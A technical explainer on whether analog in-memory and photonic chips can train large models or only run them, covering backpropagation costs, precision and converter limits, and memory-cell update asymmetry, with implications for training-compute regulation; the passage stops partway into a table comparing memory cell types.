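# Whether analog, photonic and in-memory AI chips can train models or only run them, and what follows for rules on training compute

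## What training demands of a chip and what running a model demands

Chips do two kinds of work for artificial neural networks, the type of program behind today's language models. Training sets a network's adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, by running it on examples and correcting its errors. Inference runs the trained network on new inputs without changing the weights. Developers of large models do both on digital chips, chiefly graphics processors and similar accelerators, which store numbers as bits and move them between memory and arithmetic units. A newer family of chips uses analog physical processes for the main calculation, multiplying a vector by a matrix. Analog in-memory chips do this with currents and voltages inside the memory array that stores the matrix. Photonic processors do it by modulating, splitting and detecting light.

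Designers of these chips aim mainly at inference, which means running a trained model. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) gives an economic reason: developers train a model infrequently but run it for every query, so at scale inference can account for more than 90% of the total energy and cost. Whether the chips can also train large models matters to governments because some rules attach duties to a model once its training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it) passes a set number. If the chips can only run models, training may stay on large digital clusters that governments can find and regulate, while use of the models spreads.

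### One layer and one round of training

A neural network is a stack of layers, and most of them do the same two things. A layer multiplies a list of input numbers, the vector x, by a grid of weights, the matrix W. It then applies a simple nonlinear function f to each result:

y = Wx, output = f(y)

Each entry of y is a weighted sum of all the inputs. Without the function f, the whole stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication and could not learn anything complicated. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token passes through the layers as a vector of several thousand numbers. An operation called attention mixes information between tokens.

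Inference requires only this forward pass. Training adds three more steps, which *Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) writes out for a batch of B examples.

The forward pass still computes y = Wx in every layer for every example, but the system now also stores each x for later use. It then compares the network's output with the right answer and expresses the difference as one number, the loss.

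Then comes the backward pass, or backpropagation, which computes how each weight affects the error by passing the error backward through the layers. Let δ stand for the error at a layer's output, meaning how much the loss would change if each entry of y changed slightly. To find the error one layer earlier, the system multiplies δ by the transpose of the weight matrix, Wᵀ, which is the same grid with rows and columns swapped. It then multiplies each entry by the slope of f at that point:

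δ (earlier layer) = (Wᵀδ) × f′(y of the earlier layer), entry by entry

The backward pass uses the transpose of the weight matrix because a weight that carries a signal from input 3 to output 7 in the forward pass must then carry the error signal from output 7 back to input 3.

With x and δ both in hand, the system forms the weight gradient, the direction and size of the change in each weight that would reduce the error. (Strictly, the gradient points uphill, and the system subtracts it.)

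G = (1/B) × the sum of δxᵀ over the B examples

The outer product δxᵀ multiplies every entry of δ by every entry of x. If δ is (2, −1) and x is (3, 0, 1), the result is a grid with rows (6, 0, 2) and (−3, 0, −1), the same shape as the weight matrix between three inputs and two outputs. Each training example contributes one such grid, and the gradient is their average.

Last, the optimizer updates all the weights at once. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the simplest form of this step, in which the new W is the old W minus α times the gradient, where α is a small number called the learning rate. Large models use more elaborate optimizers that keep a running average of past gradients, which requires storing at least one extra number per weight.

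The cycle then repeats with a new batch. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained the model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) on 45 trillion tokens in batches of 100.6 million, which works out to about 447,000 optimizer steps. If every step changes all 552 billion weights in the main part of the model, the run makes about 250 quadrillion weight changes, whereas inference makes none.

### Two operations per parameter, or six

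Multiplying a vector by a matrix takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. Running a model therefore costs about 2 operations per parameter for each token. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives the corresponding figure for training one matrix at a time. The forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter per token, forming the weight gradient takes another 2, and passing the error back to the previous layer takes 2 more. The total is 6. For a model with P parameters and D tokens of training data, this gives the formula that the research group EleutherAI calls the basic equation for the cost of training a transformer:

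C ≈ 6PD

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's larger model, the Pro version, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them to process any one token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. It was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula puts its pretraining at roughly 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and processing one token afterwards at about 9.8 × 10¹⁰.

The formula is an approximation. It leaves out attention between tokens, which in a standard transformer takes more computation than the other matrix work only when the text is longer than about eight times the width of the model, or around 64,000 tokens for a model about 8,000 numbers wide. The optimizer step adds very little computation because it happens once per batch, while the other work happens for every token. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, finds that the backward pass takes twice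 as much computation as the forward pass in most layers. The ratio falls to one in the first layer, which has no earlier layer to send an error to, and rises to about three when batches are so small that the update adds a significant share of the computation.

Inference has used as many operations as training once a model has processed three tokens in use for every token it was trained on. If an operation costs the same in both, inference reaches the 90% share that Ulmann and colleagues mention at 27 tokens in use per training token. A heavily used model can pass that mark, so a chip that only does inference may still have a large market.

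The second concerns which operations an analog or photonic chip can take over. Four of the six use the stored weight matrix W, either directly or transposed. The other two, the outer products, do not use W; they multiply x and δ, which both change with every example. A chip whose advantage comes entirely from storing the weights in place has no obvious advantage on that third of the work.

### How memory cells and light multiply

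Analog in-memory computing usually uses a crossbar array, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory cell at every crossing. Each cell's conductance, the ease with which it lets current through, represents one weight. To multiply, the chip applies the input vector as voltages on the rows. The current through each cell is its conductance times the voltage across it (Ohm's law), and the currents from all the cells in a column add up on their shared wire (Kirchhoff's current law). For example, if a column has two cells with conductances of 2 and 5 microsiemens, and the rows carry 0.1 and 0.2 volts, the cells pass 0.2 and 1.0 microamperes. The column's output is 1.2 microamperes, the weighted sum of the inputs. All the columns do this at once, so the time for one multiplication hardly depends on the size of the array.

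Weights are often negative but conductance cannot be, so the arrays that Wu and colleagues model subtract the output of a reference array. The same crossbar can also perform the transposed multiplication that backpropagation needs if the chip drives the columns with δ and reads the currents on the rows. This requires drivers and readout circuits that can serve both edges of the grid, which a chip built only for inference does not need.

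Around the array sit the converters, the circuits that turn digital numbers into analog signals (DACs) and back (ADCs). *Efficient In-Memory Acceleration of Sparse Block Diagonal LLMs* (2025) sets out the usual sequence:

1. DACs turn the digital inputs into analog signals.
2. The cells multiply.
3. The columns add.
4. ADCs digitize the sums.
5. Ordinary digital circuits combine the results of several arrays.

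The analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) in step 4 often take up to 60% of the energy and nearly 80% of the area of such an accelerator. Designers can give each column its own ADC for speed, or have several columns share one, which saves area but is slower. Larger arrays need higher-resolution ADCs, because a sum over more cells can take more distinct values. In an example from *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026), cells that each hold 5 bits need a 13-bit ADC when 256 of them share a column. This is one reason engineers split large weight matrices into tiles across many small arrays.

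Photonic processors do the same sum with light. The input is the brightness of the light, and the weight is a setting that determines how much of it gets through. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (Xiang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to hold that weight. A Mach–Zehnder interferometer splits a beam over two paths and recombines it, so delaying the light slightly on one path changes how much leaves by each exit. A microring, a loop of waveguide a few micrometers in radius, filters out a chosen share of one wavelength. Phase-change materials switch between a glassy and a crystalline state that transmit light differently, and they keep their state without power. In the design that *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026) examines, an array of small lasers sends in the input vector as light intensities, microrings weight each wavelength, and photodetectors add up the light that reaches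 them.

Light intensity, like conductance, is never negative. This matters more for training than for inference because errors and gradients routinely take both signs. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate*, built a chip with a 16 × 16 grid of weights that handles signs directly. It splits every input into a positive and a negative part and sends them in on two wavelengths. Each weight element is an interferometer that treats the two wavelengths in opposite ways, and subtracting the readings of two detectors leaves the signed product. The inputs can change very fast (the modulators have a measured bandwidth of 50 gigahertz), but the weights change much more slowly.

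In crossbars too, the inputs typically change quickly and the weights slowly. Engineers call this design weight-stationary because the weights stay in place while inputs stream past them. It saves the energy that a digital chip spends on repeatedly fetching weights from memory, and it is most useful when the weights never change.

All of these machines still contain a good deal of electronics. The company Lightmatter has built one of the most complete photonic processors so far. Its *A New Kind of Computer* describes a package of six chips with about a million photonic components and 50 billion transistors. The photonic components are sensitive to temperature, so dedicated circuits have to keep each one stable. According to Physics World, the processor's optical part consists of four 128 × 128 grids. The processor runs established networks such as ResNet, for images, and BERT, for text, with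 close to ordinary digital accuracy. When Ren and colleagues ran a small language model on their own chip, digital electronics still handled the nonlinear functions, the normalization between layers and token lookup.

### The two jobs side by side

| Demand on the hardware | Running a model | Training a model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Errors disturb the output but leave the weights alone | Errors enter the updates and shape every later pass |
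| Reading the weights | Forward only (W) | Forward and transposed (W and Wᵀ) |
| Writing the weights | Once, when loading the model | After every batch, up to hundreds of thousands of times |
| Stored activations | Results for earlier tokens that attention will reuse | Intermediate results of every layer, until the backward pass has used them |
| Optimizer memory | None | High-precision weights plus one or more running averages per weight |
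| Links between chips | Enough to spread one copy of the model | Also enough to combine gradients from all copies at every step |

Errors from imprecise hardware affect training and inference differently. Wu and colleagues point out that the weights are fixed during inference, so engineers can measure a particular chip's faults and tailor corrections to the finished model. During training, the weights and signals keep changing, so a correction that suited the first thousand steps may not suit the next thousand, and a bad update changes the network that computes the next update. Training partly corrects itself, because each new gradient is computed from the weights the chip actually holds. How much this helps depends on how many bits each stage needs.

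Transposed reads are harmless in a single crossbar, but problems arise in networks with many layers. Ulmann and colleagues consider backpropagation poorly suited to analog hardware because it usually requires dedicated circuitry, and mismatches between devices then produce wrong gradients. Computing the activations and their slopes digitally avoids this, but it requires converters between every pair of layers, which brings back the largest source of energy use. Fischer, Ay and colleagues make the more general point in *Beyond Silicon* (2026) that physical materials have no native backward pass. A common solution is to train a digital model of the device by ordinary backpropagation and then program the finished weights into the device itself. This is the predominant method for optical networks, according to the *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025).

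Ren and colleagues used a different method, in which their photonic chip computed the forward products, the transposed error products and the products that make up the gradient. They trained a two-layer network to 94% accuracy on a toy problem with 200 data points, so no step in the training loop is physically impossible. But the task was many orders of magnitude smaller than training a language model, and a controller outside the optical core assembled the gradients and reset the weights.

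Ren and colleagues note that training systems also reuse the same weights across a whole batch before updating them. With DeepSeek's 100.6 million tokens per batch, even a cluster that divides them among many copies of the model reads each weight far more often than it writes it. The writes are still hard because training needs so many of them and each makes a fine adjustment. According to Ulmann and colleagues, each write to a resistive memory cell takes energy and time, repeated programming wears the cells out, and the cells respond unevenly to the electrical pulses that change them. A chip that loads a model once and then runs it for months hardly has these problems.

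Training requires memory for activations, the intermediate results saved for the backward pass. For a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192, trained on batches of 4 million tokens, the textbook How To Scale Your Model calculates that saving all of them would take 84 terabytes, or about 21 megabytes per token. Running the same model also requires memory, for the key-value cache that attention reads for each new token, but by the textbook's figures this takes only about one megabyte per token at 8-bit precision. Developers reduce the training figure by discarding some activations and recomputing them when needed, as DeepSeek does. Recomputing all of them would amount to a second forward pass, which raises the computation from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8. Because activations are not weights, an array that stores weights in place does not hold them, so a training system needs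 a large conventional memory next to the analog part.

The optimizer needs its own memory. A single update is usually tiny compared with the weight it changes, so training systems commonly keep master weights, a high-precision copy in which small updates can accumulate. The optimizer also stores running averages. The widely used AdamW keeps two per weight, while Muon, which DeepSeek uses for most of its matrices, keeps one. Even one per weight means around half a trillion extra numbers for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the system has to read and rewrite at every step.

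Finally, training requires chips to exchange data. Each group of chips processes its own share of the batch, and all the groups must combine their gradients before the optimizer step to keep their copies of the model identical. Copies that only serve users don't need to exchange anything. Google now makes separate digital chips for the two jobs. According to Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, the training chip, TPU 8t, has more raw computing power and comes in units of 9,600 chips that share two petabytes of memory, with a network that can join up to a million chips into one cluster. The inference chip, TPU 8i, has more memory bandwidth and enough on-chip memory to hold a model's working data. Both chips can do either job, so a Google customer who trained on the inference chip would lose only efficiency. An analog or photonic chip built for inference, however, may lack the transposed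 readout, the durable and finely adjustable cells or the surrounding memory that training needs, and software cannot add them later.

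## Checking whether the arithmetic is precise enough for training

A 4-bit number can take 16 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 32-bit number about four billion. Developers now run finished language models at 8 or even 4 bits per number with little loss of quality, but in training they still keep some quantities at 16 or 32 bits. Most photonic chips measured so far make errors about as large as those from rounding to between 3 and 10 bits. Whether such a chip can train a model depends on which parts of training can tolerate errors of that size.

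Inference can tolerate imprecise arithmetic because most of the error is harmless. Each output of a layer is a sum of thousands of products, and rounding raises some and lowers others, so much of the error cancels. The rest matters only if it changes which token the model picks. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on models from the chipmaker NVIDIA, compares a model in 16-bit and 4-bit form. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit changed its scores on ten benchmarks by anywhere from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 1.9. The model fixed 52.2% of the software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified in both forms, and its score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond fell from 76.5% to 75.4%.

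### How a small update disappears

Suppose a chip stores each weight in 8 bits, with the 256 possible values spaced evenly from −0.1 to 0.1. Neighboring values are then 0.2/255, or about 0.0008, apart. If the optimizer computes a change of 0.00001, the new weight rounds back to the old one. A thousand such updates should move the weight by 0.01, but they leave it unchanged. They take effect only if the system adds them up somewhere else, where about 78 updates in the same direction add up to the gap between neighboring values.

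Sixteen bits may not be enough either. In BF16, the 16-bit format most common in training, the values just below 0.1 are about 0.0005 apart, so the update of 0.00001 is still lost to rounding. In FP32, a 32-bit format, they are less than a hundred-millionth apart, so master weights usually have 32 bits. At every step, the system rounds a copy of these weights to low precision for the matrix multiplications and applies the update to the originals.

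Stochastic rounding is one way to train with fewer bits. It rounds a number between two storable values up or down at random, with a higher chance of choosing the nearer one. In the example, an update of 0.00001 has a 1 in 78 chance of moving the weight by a whole step, so on average the weight moves by the right amount. *Clean* (2026), which uses the technique to store optimizer data in 8 bits, calls the loss of small updates under ordinary rounding "subtle but fatal". In the experiments in *Training with Fewer Bits* (2025), training with ordinary rounding failed to converge at a precision where stochastic rounding worked. Stochastic rounding does add noise, which larger batches help to average out.

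In *ECO*, Nikdan, Zandieh and colleagues (2026) removed the master weights altogether. Their optimizer updates the 8-bit weight, measures how much the rounding cut off, and adds that remainder to the running average of past gradients, so that later steps make up for it. With 8-bit weights it nearly matched ordinary training on models of up to 2.1 billion parameters. That is well short of the largest models, and Nikdan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that accumulating updates in 8 bits fails at large scale. Still, it shows that training doesn't always need a separate high-precision copy of every weight. The method is harder to apply on an analog chip because it needs to know exactly how much each rounding removed. A digital chip always has that figure, but an analog chip has to read a memory cell back to find out how much it changed.

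### Why gradients are delicate

A weight update can only be as accurate as the gradient used to compute it. Wu and colleagues tested this on an ordinary digital computer. They trained a very small transformer (about 220,000 weights in its main layers) to predict the text of Shakespeare character by character, and rounded one kind of quantity at a time to 8 bits. Rounding the weights or the activations made almost no difference to the final loss, though the weight test applied updates to a 16-bit master copy. Rounding the gradient path (the error signals and the finished weight gradients) severely disrupted convergence, even though all the sums stayed in 32 bits.

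They identify cancellation as the cause of the sensitivity. The gradient of a weight is a sum of contributions from every token in the batch, and these often have opposite signs. If one contribution is +10.0 and another is −9.9, the sum is 0.1, and the optimizer needs this small remainder. In the 8-bit format used in the test, representable values near 10 are 1 apart, so −9.9 rounds to −10 and the sum becomes zero. In the 16-bit format FP16, the sum is 0.1016, an error of less than 2%.

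The cancellation factor measures how bad the problem is for a given weight:

κ = (sum of the sizes of the contributions) / (size of their sum)

The factor κ equals 1 when all contributions have the same sign. In the example it is 19.9/0.1, or 199, so a 1% error in the contributions could become an error of almost 200% in the gradient. Wu and colleagues measured κ over 16,384 contributions per weight in a trained copy of the small transformer, and its average was well above 1 in all six types of weight matrix. A few weights with nearly complete cancellation raise that average, so it does not describe a typical weight. When they replayed the sums and rounded the running total after every addition, 8-bit totals quickly became inaccurate as κ rose, and even 16-bit totals had considerable errors where cancellation was strong. Their proposed analog training system therefore uses digital circuits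 to compute the weight gradients.

The replay is persuasive about running totals, but the training test is weaker evidence that gradients need more than 8 bits. Low-precision training normally multiplies gradients by a scale factor so that they fill the format's range, and the description of the test mentions no such step. The smallest positive value in that 8-bit format is about 0.002. The loss was averaged over 16,384 text positions, so the error signal at each of the network's outputs was smaller than 0.0001. Without rescaling, signals that small round to zero, and training fails because the format's range is too narrow, regardless of the number of bits.

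### Four-bit training on digital chips

Results from digital training support the same conclusion. By 2025 developers had widely adopted 8-bit training, and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips multiply 4-bit numbers two to three times as fast as 8-bit ones. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with most of its matrix multiplications in 4 bits, including those for gradients. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the same model trained in 8 bits. It scored slightly lower on coding, and its final loss was a little over 1.5% higher.

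*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes the largest such run so far. NVIDIA pretrained a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token, on 20 trillion tokens. By the 6PD formula, that is about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. To measure the effect of the low precision, the engineers branched off from the run at three points and trained each branch in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens. The gap in loss averaged under 0.4%. The run became unstable at one stage, but switching to 16 bits did not fix it, so precision was probably not the cause.

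These results are the strongest reply to the claim that training needs many bits. In the bulk of the work it does not. But "4-bit training" describes only the numbers that enter the large multiplications. In the 2025 recipe the other quantities are wider:

| Quantity | Precision in NVIDIA's 2025 recipe |
|---|---|
| Inputs to most matrix products, forward and backward | 4 bits, plus shared scales |
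| Sums inside those products | 32 bits |
| About 15% of the linear layers, mostly near the end of the network | 16 bits |
| Attention, normalization, nonlinear functions, embeddings | 16 or 32 bits |
| Weight gradients added up over the batch | 32 bits |
| Master weights and optimizer averages | 32 bits |

Some layers have to stay in higher precision. When NVIDIA put every linear layer in 4 bits, training diverged. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) reports that even with better rounding methods, an 8-billion-parameter model with every linear layer in 4 bits diverged after 300 billion tokens. With the last 15% of the network in 16 bits, the same model reached a trillion tokens with a loss less than 1.2% above that of 16-bit training. A 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model came within 0.81%.

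Agrusa and colleagues also found that weaker recipes often looked better than stronger ones in short tests, and that the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Successfully training a small network on an analog chip for a few thousand steps is therefore weak evidence that a long run at the same precision would work.

The accuracy of the 4-bit format NVFP4 doesn't show that an analog array with 4-bit cells could do most of the work in training, because that accuracy also depends on scale factors and a higher-precision total. Each number can take only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. Every block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, so a block of tiny gradients and a block of large ones can both use the full set of values. A further 32-bit factor covers the whole matrix. A chip using NVFP4 multiplies 16 pairs of numbers, applies the scales,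 and adds the result to a 32-bit total.

A crossbar column or a photodetector adds its terms physically, before any digital circuit can apply a scale, so an array that adds 128 terms at a time has to use one scale for all 128. To copy the digital format, the chip would have to stop and convert after every 16 terms, which means 256 conversions per output instead of 32 for a sum over 4,096 inputs. A crossbar does have the advantage of reading the same cells in the forward and backward passes. Digital chips can end up with slightly different rounded weights in the two passes, because each pass groups the numbers differently, and part of NVIDIA's recipe exists to prevent this.

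Whether errors lean in one direction matters as well as how large they are. Errors that do so build up over a long training run, while errors that average to zero largely cancel out, which is why digital recipes apply stochastic rounding or a related method to the gradients. Random noise in an analog circuit may do no more harm than stochastic rounding errors of the same size. But a modulator that has a slightly curved response, or that drifts as it warms up, produces errors that lean in one direction.

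### Effective bits and the cost of a converter

A maker can attach a 12-bit converter to any analog circuit, so the converter's resolution does not show how precise the computation is. The better measure is the effective number of bits, the digital precision that would give the same error as the measured analog computation. An ideal converter with b bits divides its range R into 2ᵇ steps, and rounding within a step causes a typical (root-mean-square) error of the step size divided by √12. Turning this around gives the effective number of bits for a measured error σ:

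effective bits = log₂( R / (σ√12) )

If outputs run from −1 to 1 and the typical error is 0.00226, the effective number of bits is 8. A maker who leaves out the √12 can report 1.8 more bits for the same chip. In tests on a photonic prototype, *LightMat-HP* (2026) found that digits beyond the effective number of bits mainly carried noise and distortion.

Effective bits usually fall as a chip runs faster. The photonic multiplier in *Quantization-aware Photonic Homodyne computing for Accelerated Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Simulation* (2026) achieved 8 bits at 10 billion samples per second, 7 at 40 billion and 6 at 128 billion. Six earlier photonic systems in the paper's comparison ranged from about 3 to 6 bits. The number of effective bits also depends on what researchers measure. Ren and colleagues report 8.2 for single multiplications on their chip and about 10 for sums, in which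 some of the errors cancel.

Each extra bit of precision doubles the number of levels that an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) has to tell apart. *Adaptive Block Floating-Point for Analog Deep Learning Hardware* (Basumallik, Bunandar and colleagues, 2022) estimates that an ADC's power grows roughly as 2ᵇ for b bits, so moving from 8 to 12 bits takes about 16 times as much power. It describes more than 11 bits at gigahertz speeds as potentially prohibitive. A chip can instead repeat a measurement and average the readings, but it takes four readings to halve random noise, and averaging doesn't reduce steady errors. It can also split each number into pieces, multiply the pieces separately and combine the results digitally, which takes more passes.

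The sum needs more bits than the numbers that go into it. By the formula of Basumallik and colleagues, capturing a full dot product takes about

(bits per weight) + (bits per input) + log₂(number of terms) − 1

With 8-bit weights, 8-bit inputs and 128 terms, the full sum needs 8 + 8 + 7 − 1 = 22 bits. An 8-bit ADC would discard the lowest 14. With 4-bit weights and inputs, the sum still needs 14 bits. A digital chip keeps all of these bits in its 32-bit total with little overhead, while an analog chip needs a higher-precision converter to keep them. *What is next for LLMs?*, a review of photonic hardware for language models, reports that converters occupied more than half of the chip in some photonic designs. The training system that Wu and colleagues simulated assumes 16-bit input converters and 9-bit output converters, but the researchers did not model the overhead of these converters.

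### Lightmatter's photonic processor

Basumallik and colleagues, who worked at Lightmatter, describe adaptive block floating point, the number format used in the company's photonic processor. Before each multiplication, digital circuits find the largest value in a block of numbers, store it as a 16-bit scale, and divide the block by it so that every number lies between −1 and 1. The analog part multiplies and adds the normalized numbers. Digital circuits then restore the scale and add the results of different blocks in 32 bits.

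The second technique is gain, which means amplifying the analog sum before converting it. This lets the ADC capture lower-order bits but clips any sum that is too large. Such sums are rare. If 128 terms have random signs, their sum is typically about 11 times the size of one term, far below the maximum of 128 times, so the top three bits of the result are usually unused. In tests that modeled the analog noise, six standard inference tasks all stayed within 1% of their 32-bit quality with blocks of 8 numbers. With blocks of 128, which use the hardware much more efficiently, four of the six did so without further training, and the other two did so only after their models were trained further to tolerate the errors.

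Lightmatter announced the finished processor in April 2025. It performs 65.5 trillion operations per second using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. The company calls these 16-bit operations, but that describes the number format, not necessarily the precision of the optical computation. The processor ran ResNet, BERT and a program that plays Atari games, and Lightmatter says these networks came close to 32-bit digital accuracy without retraining.

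Other accounts are more mixed. In *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (2026), Liu, Hua and colleagues, who work for a competitor, report that the processor reached 97.8% of the digital accuracy on CIFAR-10, a test with ten classes of small images. Xiang and colleagues list 86.4% on that test, 83.2% for a tiny version of BERT judging film reviews, and a score of only 12 on a question-answering task. heise's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*, a German press report, puts the processor at 90% of a conventional chip's accuracy on images and just under 30% on questions in natural language. It quotes Mario Chemnitz, a University of Jena photonics researcher not involved in the work, who considers the accuracy still inadequate and thinks too little detail has been published for a conclusive evaluation.

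These are all inference results, and sorting images into ten classes tolerates imprecision better than many inference tasks. The results do not show that the processor could compute usable gradients. Lightmatter sees an opportunity in the falling precision of AI models, because the energy that photonic computing uses rises at least exponentially with precision. That argument is sound, but digital chips also get faster with each bit of precision that developers give up.

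Lightmatter's priorities have shifted from photonic processors to optical links. Its 2025 announcement opens with the statement that the problem to solve today "is interconnecting millions of chips". The products in its October 2026 release (Lightmatter, 2026) are optical links and lasers for connecting conventional processors. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* lists the photonic processor under "The Future", with an offer to receive updates. Optical links avoid the precision problem because the light only carries digital bits between chips that compute electronically. They also make large digital training clusters easier to build.

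### Figures to ask a chip's maker for

A bit count on a data sheet may describe the converters, the number format or the computation. These figures are more useful for judging whether a chip could train:

1. The effective number of bits of a complete matrix product, measured over the whole array at the advertised speed, together with the formula behind it. The maker should give it separately for the forward product and for the transposed product that carries the errors back.
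2. The number of terms the array adds before each conversion, and the resolution of the ADC. Together with the precision of the weights and inputs, these show how many bits of each sum the chip throws away.
3. The number of values that share one scale factor. In NVFP4 it is 16.
4. The average error, reported separately from the random spread, and how far it drifts over hours of operation.
5. The precision of the weight gradients, the master weights and the optimizer's averages, and which piece of hardware holds them. If the answer is a digital processor beside the array, that processor is part of the training system.
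6. The loss after a long training run, next to that of a 16-bit digital run with the same model and data. For a language model, a comparison that stops after a few billion tokens is too short to settle the matter.
7. The energy per operation at the stated precision, including the converters, any repeated readings and the digital work of scaling.

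## Checking whether the memory cells can take the weight updates

A digital chip overwrites a stored number, but a crossbar array changes a weight by sending voltage pulses that rearrange atoms or ions inside the cell. Training requires so many of these changes that it depends on how finely a cell's value can be adjusted, how evenly that value moves up and down, and how many changes the cell can take before it wears out.

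Loading a finished model is easier than training one because the controller can check each cell as it programs it. *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator* (Falcone, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) describes an array of 32 resistive memory (ReRAM) cells that IBM built. In such a cell, a thin conducting filament runs through an oxide layer, and pulses raise or lower its conductance. The controller sent a pulse, read the cell, and repeated this until the conductance was close enough to the target. It took about 11 pulses per cell to get within 2% and about 89 to get within 0.2%. That is practical once per model, but checking every cell at every update would make training far too slow. Most methods for training in the array therefore send pulses without checking the result.

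### Updating a whole array at once

The gradient from one training example is the outer product of the errors δ and the inputs x. A pulsed update produces this product physically, as Li and colleagues describe:

1. Each row of the array carries a random train of short pulses. The larger the row's input, the more likely a pulse is in any time slot.
2. Each column carries a similar train, with a pulse probability proportional to its error.
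3. A cell changes only when a row pulse and a column pulse coincide. It then moves by one step, and the polarity of the pulses determines the direction.

Suppose a row has a pulse in 50% of the slots and a column has one in 20%. The pulses coincide in 10% of the slots, so over ten slots the cell where the row and column cross changes by one step on average. Halving the input halves the average change, as gradient descent requires. An array of 512 rows and 512 columns can update all 262,144 cells at once with 1,024 pulse trains. Li and colleagues estimate that this takes about 31 nanoseconds.

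The smallest change one pulse can make is the write granularity, Δw_min. The number of states is the cell's full range divided by Δw_min. When an update is smaller than one step, the random pulses act as a physical form of stochastic rounding, with the same added noise. But the steps are very coarse. If a cell with 22 states covers weights from −0.1 to 0.1, one step is about 0.009, and an update of 0.00001 has a 1 in 900 chance of producing a pulse.

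### Why weights drift toward the symmetric point

Upward and downward pulses rarely have the same effect. A cell near the top of its range has little room left to rise, so upward pulses barely move it while downward pulses move it a lot. Two response functions, q₊ and q₋, describe how the size of a step depends on the present weight w:

after an upward pulse: new w = w + Δw_min × q₊(w)

after a downward pulse: new w = w − Δw_min × q₋(w)

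Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements*, split these into a symmetric part F, the average of the two responses, and an asymmetric part G, half the difference between them:

F = (q₋ + q₊)/2, G = (q₋ − q₊)/2

It follows that q₊ = F − G and q₋ = F + G. If training asks for a positive change Δw, the cell delivers Δw × (F − G). If Δw is negative, the cell delivers Δw × (F + G). The absolute value |Δw| lets one formula cover both cases:

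new w = w + Δw × F(w) − |Δw| × G(w)

Gradient descent asks for Δw = −αg, where g is the gradient and α the learning rate. Adding ζ for the random error of moving in whole steps gives the full analog update:

new w = w − αg × F(w) − α|g| × G(w) + ζ

In digital memory G is zero, so the extra term disappears. In an analog cell the term causes trouble near the best weights, where the gradients from different examples have opposite signs and average to zero. Because |g| is never negative, its average stays above zero, and the extra term does not cancel out.

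A simple cell might have a range from −1 to 1, with q₊ = 1 − w and q₋ = 1 + w, so that F is 1 and G equals w. If the weight is at 0.5 and the update from one training example is +0.01, the weight rises by only 0.005. If the update from the next example is −0.01, the weight falls by 0.015. The two updates should cancel, but the weight has dropped by 0.01. At −0.5, the same pair of updates would raise it. Upward and downward steps match only at zero, where G is zero. Zero is the cell's symmetric point, and noisy gradients pull the weight toward it even if the network was already right.

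Wu, Xiao and colleagues show that for a cell of this type, with a range from −τ to τ, training behaves as if someone had added a penalty to the loss:

loss + (Σ/2τ) × w²

Here Σ is the average size of the noise in the gradient. For a loss of (w − b)²/2, the best weight is b, but the penalty makes the weight settle at b/(1 + Σ/τ). With Σ = 0.25 and τ = 1, a weight that should be 0.5 settles at 0.4. Digital training often deliberately adds a mild penalty of this kind, called weight decay, and its designers choose the strength. In an analog array, the strength depends on the noise and the cells, and each cell has its own symmetric point.

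### A floor under the error

Training for longer does not remove this error. Li and colleagues prove a bound for plain analog gradient descent after T steps:

average squared distance from the best weights ≤ (a term that shrinks like 1/√T) + 4σ²S + R × Δw_min

Here σ² is the variance of the gradient noise. S and R both grow as weights approach the ends of the cells' range. The last two terms don't depend on the number of steps, so they form a floor set by gradient noise and write granularity.

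Lowering the learning rate α doesn't reduce the drift relative to useful progress, because both are proportional to α. It doesn't remove the granularity error either, because smaller requested updates produce fewer pulses but each pulse stays the same size. In digital training, by contrast, a lower learning rate reduces the effect of gradient noise.

Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound by constructing a problem on which the error stays at or above a level of the same form, σ²S + R × Δw_min. A tighter analysis therefore could not remove the floor from the general result. But the lower bound is for one fixed learning rate, and both bounds measure the distance to a single best set of weights, which a large neural network does not have. The bounds explain why plain analog training stalls, but they cannot be used to predict how good a particular language model would be.

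Simulations suggest that analog training can lose a lot of accuracy even on easy tasks. Wu, Xiao and colleagues trained a small image network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that digitally trained networks classify almost perfectly. With plain analog gradient descent, the network's accuracy stalled at about 80%.

### Three kinds of memory cell

Better cells would lower the floor. In phase-change memory (PCM), steps up and down differ because turning glassy and turning crystalline are different physical processes. ReRAM has a similar problem because its filaments form and rupture unequally. Electrochemical memory (ECRAM) works more like a small battery. *A comprehensive review of advanced trends* describes a three-terminal cell in which a voltage on a gate moves ions into or out of a conducting channel. The amount of charge controls the change, which makes the steps fairly symmetric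 and predictable.

| Property | PCM | ReRAM | ECRAM |
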